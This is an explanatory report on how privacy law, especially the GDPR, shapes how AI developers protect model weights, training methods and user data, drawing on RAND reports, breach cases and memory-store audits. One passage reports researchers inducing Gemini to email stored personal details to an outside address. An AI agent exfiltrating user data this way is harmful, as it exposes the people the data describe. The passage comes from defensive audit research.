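# How privacy law affects which assets AI developers protect most

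## What do AI developers protect, and for what reasons?

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train large AI models and sell access to them. They hold their own secrets and records about their customers, and must decide how strongly to guard each. Strong protection costs money and slows down work, so no developer gives everything the strongest kind. Much of the discussion of this choice has focused on the models themselves, because someone who stole one could gain dangerous abilities. Data-protection law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives developers a separate reason to protect information. Under the GDPR, people have rights over information that describes them, and whoever holds it has duties towards them. Developers must therefore secure some material that would be of little obvious use to a rival or someone building weapons.

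### Three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts and answers well. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on their own hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

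Training methods (T) are the code, techniques and know-how that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights", a slightly wider term that also covers ways of running a finished model more cheaply. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. That idea fits into a few sentences, whereas a complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. The same method can be in a code repository, in an internal document and in the memory of the engineers who wrote it. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

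User data (U) is what customers give an AI service or what the service records about them. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help in a dispute over rent. The service then holds a conversation log with the tenant's questions and the model's replies, along with the lease the tenant uploaded. Its memory store, which keeps facts for later conversations, may now record that the user rents a flat and is two months behind. Account details add a name, an email address and perhaps a payment record. The data also includes information about the landlord, who may never have used the service. A thief cannot run a model with a hundredth of its weight file, but stealing a hundredth of the conversation logs completely exposes everyone in that portion.

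An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 suggests how differently the three assets can fare. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered the company's business systems through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, and it said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. This is roughly what one would expect if customer records sit in ordinary business software and weights do not. It is harder to tell whether training methods were exposed, because they are found in internal messages as well as source code.

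### Whose loss counts

Each reason for protecting an asset rests on somebody's loss, and the simplest way to tell the reasons apart is to ask whose.

The safety rationale is that if thieves obtained a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Six months earlier, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly judged too risky to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. Holding a model back achieves little if someone can steal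 its weights. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk gets only a brief mention and that the company plays down the danger.

The commercial reason for protecting all three assets is to avoid losing money or the company's lead over rivals. Weights are the product, and methods are used to make the next one. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that improves AI, without which the company expects to lose to its competitors. User data matters because customers care how a supplier handles it. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with the model Claude Fable among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with others such as unpopular models and a strong competitor. This is one commentator's explanation, but it suggests that how long a company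 keeps data can hurt its business even if none is lost or stolen.

The privacy rationale is based on the loss to the data subject, the GDPR's term for the person the data describe. In the example above, the tenant and the landlord are both data subjects. Their loss does not depend on anyone else's gain. Someone can lose a job or a marriage over a leaked conversation about an illness or a debt, even if the thief earns nothing from it and the developer's share price does not move.

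A single theft can matter for more than one reason, and may matter far more for one than for another. RAND's 2024 report starts from this mismatch. It says that developers have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, but that once a model bears on national security, the public also has an interest in its protection, and the idiosyncratic views of one company's security team can have consequences far outside the company.

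### Why RAND singled out weights

The same researchers listed what an attacker might want from an AI developer, including the model's architecture (its structural design), training data and source code. User data is not on the list. They chose to deal only with the model's weights, and gave two reasons for doing so.

Developers protected model weights partly because of the risk of theft. Weights combine the results of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive to develop. Reproducing them would require all three, but someone who steals them needs only the architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough hardware to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer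 can't recall it. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

RAND's other reason for picking weights was that defenders have a decent chance of protecting them, which is separate from how much harm their loss would do. Terabytes of weights are slow to move, and the transfer is comparatively easy to notice. Few people need to read the whole file, so a company can keep a few copies behind software that lets staff use the model without copying it. By contrast, a departing engineer can remember an architecture, and training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

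RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a system by the strongest attacker it could probably hold off. SL1 is enough against an amateur working alone for a few days with up to $1,000. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is meant for criminal groups of about ten experienced people with $1 million, and for insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant for the standard operations of leading state hackers, with perhaps 100 people working for a year on $10 million. SL5 is meant for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below, and the number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable and thought reaching it would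 probably take help from national security agencies. The experts RAND consulted agreed closely on the two lowest levels and much less on the top two. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The scale partly helps protect user data. It introduces multifactor authentication, prompt software updates and disk encryption at SL1 or SL2, and these protect customer records along with everything else on the network. The copy-resistant interfaces of SL3 and the isolated storage of SL4 are for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel scale for training methods, using the same five classes of attacker, and they note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. Neither report has a scale for user data.

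### Three rationales, three orders

If a developer ranked the three assets by a single rationale at a time, it might arrive at something like the following.

| Rationale | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Weights (W): a thief can use the model at once | Methods (T): they help only those who can train models | User data (U): it neither runs a model nor, for the most part, helps anyone build one |
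| Commercial | Methods (T): a rival can apply them to every later model | User data (U): customers who lose trust take their business elsewhere | Weights (W): newer models soon overtake them |
| Commercial, if weights keep their value longer | Methods (T): same reason | Weights (W): a rival gains a product it could not yet make | User data (U): customers are easier to win back than a lead |
| Privacy | User data (U): much of it is about identifiable people | Weights (W): they may have memorised personal data | Methods (T): they contain little about anyone |

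These rankings are illustrative, and companies may differ. For example, a developer that sells only to businesses and deletes conversations immediately has less user data to lose, and one that releases its weights publicly doesn't need to protect them from theft.

Weights rank above methods in the safety order but below them in the commercial order because the likely thieves differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen model works immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A competing AI company has all three, unlike a terrorist group, and would gain more from the method than from the weights because it can use the method to improve successive generations of models. The place of methods in the safety order is debatable. Someone who worries mainly about hostile states, which can train their own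 models, could put methods first there too. Someone else might rank them lower, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard it as highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI harms society at all. They single out techniques for improving a finished model for particular attention, because a small team can afford to apply them to models that anyone can download.

How high weights rank commercially depends on how fast they lose value. According to the same report, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, and with hardware prices unchanged, a rival using up-to-date methods could match a model trained with $100 million of computing for about $50 million after eight months and $12.5 million after two years. A thief who steals the weights late in that period saves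 very little. But the calculation assumes that the rival keeps up with the methods, and an eleven-year average is a rough guide to any one model. If a developer holds a model that nobody else can approach, or one that it has not released, the weights may be worth more to a competitor than the goodwill of the developer's customers, and the alternative commercial order applies.

### A duty owed to other people

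The table puts privacy in a row like the others, which is slightly misleading because the privacy rationale is of a different kind from the other two.

A company may publish its own training methods or release its model weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that once the weights are public, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. If the company loses its lead as a result, it chose to accept that loss. The same reasoning does not allow it to publish its customers' conversations, because the customers would bear the loss.

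The safety rationale also considers other people's losses, but it treats those people as a population. No particular person has a claim against a developer for leaving its weights at SL2. When RAND wrote in 2024, the frameworks that matched security to a model's dangers were voluntary commitments by the companies. Legislators have since begun to regulate the most capable models, but the rationale is still based on the total amount of harm, so it allows trade-offs between protecting different assets. For example, it favours moving two engineers from protecting conversation logs to protecting weights if that would prevent more harm overall.

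Privacy law leaves developers less free to make that trade-off. A developer owes each data subject a legal duty to secure the personal data it holds, to a standard that depends on the risk to those people, and it cannot waive the duty because another asset matters more to it. The duty also covers the tenant's landlord, who never agreed to the service's terms and has no say in its security budget. Strong protection for weights does not fulfil the duty to either of them if the logs are unsecured.

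An asset's rank for privacy therefore means something different from its rank in the other two orders. Ranking third for safety is a reason to spend less on protecting an asset, but ranking second for privacy is not, because the duty applies to any personal data the weights contain, even if the conversation logs contain much more. User data ranks first for privacy, but a developer can still guard its weights much more heavily than its conversation logs without breaking data-protection rules, provided that the logs' security is adequate when judged by itself.

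## What does user data contain, and what happens when it leaks?

The security that user data needs depends on what the data contains and how it tends to leak. Conversation logs, uploaded files and memory stores are created in different ways, and each reveals different things about different people.

### Conversation logs

A language model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the service resends the earlier messages with each new one and has to store the transcript at least until the conversation ends. Most consumer services keep it much longer so that users can return to old conversations, and some also use it to detect abuse or train later models. Staff may read it too. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

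Search engines also record what people ask, but a search is usually a few words long. People tell a chatbot much more because detail improves the answer. The tenant in the rent dispute will probably explain how much they owe, why they stopped paying and what the landlord said.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how much of this detail concerns health. They studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had exported and donated. Software first removed names, places and phone numbers. A language model then read the users' messages, sorted any health information into seven kinds and scored the privacy risk of each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The researchers checked 200 of the model's judgements by hand and found 94% correct.

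About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, though much of it was mild. The most common kind was the user's age, sex or occupation, given as background to a health question, followed by diet, exercise and sleep. Of those conversations, 16% described symptoms, 8.6% named a hospital or doctor, and 8.1% revealed something stigmatized, such as a mental illness, a sexually transmitted infection or drug use. Of all the conversations, 3.62% scored 4 or 5 for risk.

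The 21% may be somewhat high. The researchers told the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or a drug was describing their own health unless they said otherwise. A question about a sick relative still reveals something about the relative, though. Excluding disclosures that scored only 2 lowers the share to about 7%, or roughly a dozen conversations per participant. The rate may also differ in countries where doctors are cheaper and easier to see, since Zaman and Hoque chose places where many people use a chatbot instead of a doctor.

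### Uploaded files

Users upload files for the model to work on, such as a contract to summarise or a test result to explain. The service extracts the text for the model and usually stores the original file with the conversation.

Users write their own prompts, but someone else often wrote the files they attach, and for another purpose. Users also tend to upload a whole document when only one clause is relevant. The tenant's lease may contain the landlord's home address and bank details, which are irrelevant to the dispute. Employees who do the same at work can upload customer lists, unpublished accounts and source code. Zaman and Hoque analysed only the users' messages, so their totals probably exclude any medical reports attached as files.

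### Memory stores

Software builds a memory store during conversations by picking out facts that may be useful later and saving them, often as short entries. The service then adds the relevant entries to the model's input in later conversations. Users can ask a service to save something but rarely do. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 memory entries belonging to 766 of their participants, and in 95% of cases the message just before the save contained no request to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store" in several languages, so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but the figure in an earlier study of ChatGPT was similar, at 96%.

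A memory store can reveal more than the conversations behind it, even though it contains far less text. The participants with memory entries had about nine each, whereas the median participant had 75 conversations. Someone who steals the logs has to find the revealing passages among the recipes and homework, but the memory store is already a summary of the person. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, with the details altered, a single entry records that a user is 52, runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. Together these facts could identify the farmer to most of the neighbours, although each alone might identify nobody.

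Summaries also lose context. A user who mentions a cough one evening may get an entry about a persistent cough, and a novelist who asks about addiction could get one about being an addict. Deleting a conversation does not always delete the entries it produced in the memory store.

Zaman and Hoque's own figures don't support their claim that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. The high-risk share was 3.63% of memory entries, practically the same as in the logs, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller part of the health information in memory than in conversations. They also report that 41% of memory entries contained health information, but more than half of those received the lowest risk score. A memory store is revealing because it combines facts about one person, which scoring entries one at a time does not capture. But a thief with all the logs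 could have a language model write a similar summary, so the memory store adds most to a theft when the logs are gone or better protected.

The study covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026 OpenAI had made a general summary the default, and users no longer see individual entries unless they switch back.

People want AI services to forget more than health information. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American users who had told an AI service something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the incidents into 15 kinds of information, some of which, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, fall outside the usual lists of sensitive data. They recruited only people who had had such an experience, so the survey doesn't measure how common it is. The available remedies are crude. Users can turn memory off altogether,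 delete entries one by one, or start a temporary conversation, which helps only if they know in advance that they will say something they don't want kept.

### An audit of five agents

These controls are useful only if people can see what a service has stored and if deletion removes it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested both on five commercial AI agents: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion app Replika.

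The researchers invented two people, each with 83 attributes, including a passport number, a blood type and a bankruptcy. They chose unusual values that an agent would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts and worked the details into ordinary conversations without asking the agents to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, which left only the memory store, and looked for each attribute. They read the page where the service displays its memories, asked the agent what it remembered about the user, and then asked about the attributes one at a time. Finally, they deleted the memory store, waited 48 hours and repeated the questions. With all the variants and repetitions, they ran about 3,800 sessions.

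| Agent | Attributes stored | Attributes visible on the memory page | Direct questions answered correctly before memory deletion | Direct questions answered correctly after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

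The two approximate figures for Replika follow from the averages Jarin and colleagues give for all five agents. An attribute counted as stored if it appeared even once, so the storage figures are higher than the shares of questions answered.

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes, including every financial detail and 91% of the health details, but its memory page displayed only 33. Claude stored the fewest, 26, and displayed 21 of them, but it also stored every financial detail. On average, asking about each attribute individually revealed 21 percentage points more of them than the memory page did. A user who finds nothing alarming on the page may therefore be wrong about what the service holds.

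The results on deletion are more troubling but also harder to interpret. After the researchers had deleted everything, ChatGPT could still reveal a persona's estrangement from their parents, bowel disease and drug use. Gemini and Claude disclosed almost nothing in response to direct questions, but every agent disclosed something once the researchers added indirect prompts. Some providers warn that deletion takes time, so a service that finishes deleting data after a week would have failed a test at 48 hours. Copilot's figure is especially puzzling because it answered only 1.9% of direct questions after deletion in a second set of trials, which fed in the same kinds of details by another route. This looks more like a delay or fault affecting particular accounts than a practice of keeping everything. The sample is also small, with two invented people using free accounts, and the product changes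 every few months.

In that second set of trials, the personas pasted in documents and emails that happened to contain wording an agent could take as a request to remember. Copilot stored 65.1% of attributes, up from 39.8%, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Claude also stored half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, after storing none before. Text that a user pastes in for a single task can end up in a lasting profile.

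Jarin and colleagues also showed that a memory store can leak without anyone breaking into the company's storage. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself in their tests. The researchers got it to include stored details in emails to an outside address, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The data was invented, and they describe no real victim.

### Software faults and public links

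An early leak of real user data came from a programming error rather than an attack. On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source library used by ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and sometimes the first message of a new one. OpenAI took the service offline and later said the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. No misuse of the data came to light.

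Users have also published conversations without realising how public they were. ChatGPT let users share a conversation through a link, and in 2025 thousands of these conversations appeared in Google's search results. According to the business news site TechRound, the links had no access controls and nothing stopped search engines from indexing them. One user had asked how to manage depression without medication. OpenAI withdrew the feature and worked with search engines to remove the pages. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes a researcher who collected 143,000 publicly accessible conversations from several AI services and found credentials for cloud computing accounts among them. Someone who steals such a credential may be able to get into a company's other systems.

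### Storage left open

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz had found the database quickly with routine scanning, so others could have too, but nobody has shown that they did.

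A similar lapse in October 2026 involved 302.ai, an aggregator (a company that sells access to many developers' models through one account). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the leak exposed 17.6 million files, including private conversations and business documents. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the total at over 18 million and attributes the leak to a database that the company had left unprotected online. The developers of the underlying models could have done little to prevent this, since the storage belonged to the aggregator.

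Nobody has confirmed malicious access to the 302.ai files, but that is only mildly reassuring. Copying files from an open store doesn't require a break-in, and the company can detect it only if it kept good records of who connected. The people in the logs would also struggle to discover misuse, because someone who receives a blackmail message or a suspiciously well-informed phishing email usually cannot tell which company lost the information.

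Unsecured AI systems are common. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests) exposed on the internet, and that only 2% had a basic login check. Many of these may be hobby projects with no customers, so the figure is better evidence of careless habits than of leaked user data.

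### Suppliers under attack

The clearest evidence of actual theft comes from a study of inference providers, which run models on their own hardware for other businesses. An aggregator such as OpenRouter sends each prompt to one of these providers, and the user may not know which one.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as a web address, a password, or keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone tried a key, the researchers knew that person had read the prompt, and could tell which prompt it was and where the team had sent it.

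According to Dragos, attackers had broken into at least three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest intrusion dated back to mid-July and that none of the three knew about it until Dragos contacted them. In other cases, intermediaries read the prompts or passed them to companies that should never have received them, even when the sender had selected "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies after processing them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, points out that this setting does not protect prompts from an intruder who reads them as they arrive.

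OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass a check, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter also notified customers who might have been affected. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December, it had not named the providers it removed.

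This is the only one of these cases with direct evidence that outsiders took material from prompts and tried to use it. The victims were decoys, but real customers were sending prompts to the same providers. The method probably undercounts, since it detects only readers who act on the bait. It would miss someone who collects prompts for their personal or commercial content and ignores the passwords.

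Other suppliers may be no better defended. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Black Kite found unpatched critical flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies. Intruders often get in through known flaws that a company has been slow to fix, though having such a flaw doesn't mean a company has been breached.

### Configuration, suppliers or core systems?

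Both developers and their suppliers have leaked user data. DeepSeek left its own database open, and the 2023 bug was in ChatGPT itself. Nobody had to break in to cause either of these leaks, the 302.ai leak or the exposure of shared links. Intruders did break into the inference providers and Anthropic. At Anthropic, Cathedral's agents got in through third-party software and reached customer details but no conversations. In none of these cases did an attacker break into a leading developer's core systems and take its conversation logs.

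If these cases are typical, the defences user data needs most are fairly ordinary. A password would have kept strangers out of DeepSeek's database, and closer checks on suppliers might have caught some of the providers that ignored the zero-retention setting. The measures RAND proposes against the most capable states would have made little difference in either case. A developer could isolate its weights perfectly and still have conversations leak through an aggregator's storage or a badly designed sharing button.

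But these cases may not be typical, because most of them were discovered in ways that are more likely to reveal simple failures. Security researchers can scan the internet for open databases without anyone's permission, and users notice when strangers' conversations appear in their accounts. Neither group can see inside a developer's internal network, where a skilled intruder would try to leave no sign. The inference providers that Dragos caught did not know that anyone was reading their customers' prompts, in at least one case for about four months. A developer might not know either if a more careful attacker had copied its logs.

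## What does data-protection law require a developer to do?

European law already requires the ordinary precautions that could have prevented some of these leaks. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers almost any handling of personal data by software, including storage, so it applies to chatbots even though it doesn't mention them. It also applies to companies with no European office, whether in California or Hangzhou, if they offer services to people in the EU, even for free. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, so the tenant who asks a chatbot about the rent has no duties to the landlord under it, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot.

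### Controllers and processors

The GDPR divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The developer of a consumer chatbot is usually the controller, because it decides whether the service has a memory store, what goes into it and how long to keep conversations. When a business buys access to a model, the business is usually the controller and the developer is its processor. For example, a letting agency that uses a model to answer tenants' letters is the controller because it chooses what data to send and for what purpose.

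| Duty | Consumer chat (developer usually the controller) | Business service (developer usually the processor) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to collect and keep | Developer | Customer, within the options the developer offers |
| Security (Article 32) | Developer | Both |
| Assessing high-risk uses in advance (Article 35) | Developer | Customer, with the developer's help |
| Reporting a breach (Articles 33 and 34) | Developer tells the regulator and, if the risk is high, the people affected | Developer tells the customer, which does the rest |
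| Proving compliance with the principles (Article 5) | Developer | Customer, which needs evidence from the developer |

A company's role depends on what it does with the data, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself what the data is used for counts as a controller for that use. A developer that trained models on its business customers' prompts for its own benefit would have a controller's duties for that training.

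Article 28 also requires a controller to use only suppliers ("processors") that offer sufficient guarantees. The contract must oblige the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential, allow audits, and delete or return all the data when the service ends. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it passes work to another company, and must impose the same obligations on that company. These rules cover the whole chain from an aggregator to an inference provider, but Dragos found that some intermediaries pass prompts on regardless. A small business that rents a model by the token has a right to audit its supplier but is unlikely to have the staff or bargaining power to do so.

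### Holding less data

Two of the general principles in Article 5 limit how much data there is to steal. Under data minimisation, a controller may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed retention period. A service can keep a conversation for years if the user wants to return to it, but engineers who copied it to investigate a crash should delete the copy once they have fixed the fault. Safety monitoring can be a reason to keep more. Article 5 also requires controllers to keep personal data secure, which it calls "integrity and confidentiality", and its accountability principle makes them responsible for showing that they comply with all the others.

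Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into a product and its default settings. Saving memory entries that nobody requested, as ChatGPT usually does, is not necessarily unlawful, because the developer can argue that personalisation is the purpose and that users can switch it off. But it would need to explain why personalisation requires each kind of fact, and a passport number, for example, rarely improves a chatbot's advice. Article 25 also forbids defaults that make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. It is debatable whether ChatGPT's shared links broke that rule. Users created the links themselves, but someone who sends a link to a friend may not realise that a search engine could find it.

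Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as information about health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. The best-known exception, explicit consent, works better for a form that asks for medical history than for a chat window, where users mention illnesses in passing. Someone who asks about a sick sister also cannot consent on her behalf. Article 32 requires stronger security for sensitive data because a breach would do more harm, although Article 9 itself contains no security measures.

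Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the risks in writing before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale processing of sensitive data. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. A general-purpose chatbot with a memory store and millions of users would probably need such an assessment.

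Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees many AI products before they launch, because it is the lead regulator for technology companies with European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, outside any formal inquiry, and the aim is to change a design before it reaches users. The DPC's observations on AI have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for security. This suggests that the supervision is mainly about what companies do with data, though the DPC may still examine how well they guard it.

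The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) covers agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. It says several unnamed companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and have now committed not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR. One of its concerns is that the people who write to the user are unlikely to know an agent is reading their messages. The statement's restrictions apply only to training and set no security standard for agents, although a company that keeps messages out of its training data has one less copy to protect.

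### The Article 32 test on one memory store

Article 32 requires controllers and processors to provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementing a measure, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The United Kingdom kept this test after leaving the EU, and its version of the article, *Security of processing*, differs only in small details of wording.

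The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how to apply the test in case C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). The first stage is to identify the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, judging how likely and severe they are in the particular case. The second is to check whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing.

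A consumer chatbot with memory stores for 10 million users would hold 90 million entries if each store had nine, roughly the average in Zaman and Hoque's sample. If 3.63% of them were high-risk, as in that sample, the database would contain about 3.3 million entries like the one about the farmer's depression. Real proportions would vary by country and product, but the database could still cause harm under any plausible estimate.

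The first stage might produce a table like this one. The ratings are illustrative.

| How the data could leak | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave the database open to the internet | Moderate: it happened to DeepSeek and 302.ai | Very high, since it exposes every user |
| An intruder gets in through a supplier or a stolen staff login | Moderate | Very high if the login gives access to the whole database |
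| Someone gets into one user's account | High across 10 million accounts | High for that user, especially if the intruder is a partner or employer |
| An outsider tricks an agent into sending out stored facts | Uncertain: researchers have done it only with invented people | High for each user affected |
| A leading state makes the database a top priority | Low | Very high, especially for dissidents and journalists |

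In the second stage, the nature and purpose of the processing count against the developer. The entries summarize people's lives, and most users did not ask for them. Their purpose also makes them harder to secure, because the service has to be able to read them whenever it adds them to a conversation.

Article 32 lists encryption as one possible measure, and it is cheap and widely available. A thief who steals an encrypted disk or backup can't read it without the key. But the program that fetches memories must be able to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls that program can read them too. The developer could therefore keep the keys in a separate system and let the program open only the store of the user who is logged in. Someone who tried to copy a million stores would then need a separate permission for each one, and the attempt should set off an alarm long before it finished.

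Other measures follow from the remaining rows. Regular scans from outside the network would find an open database, as Wiz's scan did, and multifactor authentication would make staff and user accounts harder to take over. An agent could ask the user before it sends stored facts to a new address. The service could decline to save card numbers and passwords, and let other entries expire. Article 32 also mentions regular testing, which could include deletion tests like those of Jarin and colleagues. Backups help the developer restore lost data, another aim of Article 32, but they may also preserve entries that a user has deleted.

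Cost matters most in the last row of the table. RAND proposed isolated storage for weights at SL4, but a memory store can't be isolated in the same way because it has to respond whenever any of 10 million people starts typing. A developer could process memories inside sealed hardware that its own staff cannot read, but this would need a much larger redesign. Apple has offered such a service since 2024, so a developer can no longer dismiss the idea as experimental. It could still reasonably decide that the expense is disproportionate for most users and let those who face unusual danger turn memory off, but it should then record its reasons.

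### What a breach proves

The developer would need that written record if someone sued it after a leak. Case C-340/21 began after the media reported in July 2019 that intruders had entered the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from those systems were online. The breach affected more than 6 million people. One of them, known as VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) for the fear that someone would misuse the data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. VB appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

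The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove inadequate security. It reasoned that the GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate it. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if any successful attack proved those measures inadequate.

In its other main answer, which helped VB, the court said that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. It reasoned that victims' right to compensation would be much weaker if they had to prove the measures were inappropriate. This matters a great deal for AI services, because users can't inspect how a developer stores conversations.

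Courts must examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written policy is not enough. An expert's report may help, but a court cannot treat it as automatically decisive. *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that a controller may have to compensate people even when criminals carried out the attack, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

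*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary in a data-protection law journal, describes this as the first CJEU judgment specifically on those requirements. The judgment doesn't list adequate measures, so much depends on the facts. Suppose an intruder uses a previously unknown flaw to get into the memory store described above, and an alarm stops the copying after 200 users. If the developer can produce its risk assessment, its test results and a record of what the intruder opened, it has a good chance of showing that its security was appropriate. A company that left the same database open without a password could also offer evidence, but it is hard to imagine what would persuade a judge. If it kept no record of who connected, it could not show that the damage was small.

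### A minimum, with no ranking

The Article 32 test concerns only particular personal data and the people they describe. The relevant cost is the cost of protecting those data, and the developer's other assets are not among the listed factors.

The GDPR requires a developer to protect conversation logs with measures that suit the risk. It does not require the developer to guard them as heavily as model weights or to spend a given share of its budget on them. A developer with a security budget of €100 million could comply by spending €5 million on user data if that paid for suitable measures, while another with the same budget could spend €40 million and fail because it overlooked an unprotected backup. A developer may lawfully give weights or training methods stronger protection, but the GDPR applies if doing so involves reading people's conversations.

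However, a developer can't answer a claim like VB's by saying that its weights were more important. It might argue that security engineers are scarce and that diverting them makes a measure more expensive. That argument could help justify not doing an elaborate redesign, but not failing to put a password on a database.

The GDPR covers a model's weights only to the extent that they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators should judge each case. If someone's personal data can be extracted from a model, Article 32 requires the developer to secure it in proportion to the harm that extraction would do to that person. This assessment does not cover whether a thief could use the model to attack a power grid.

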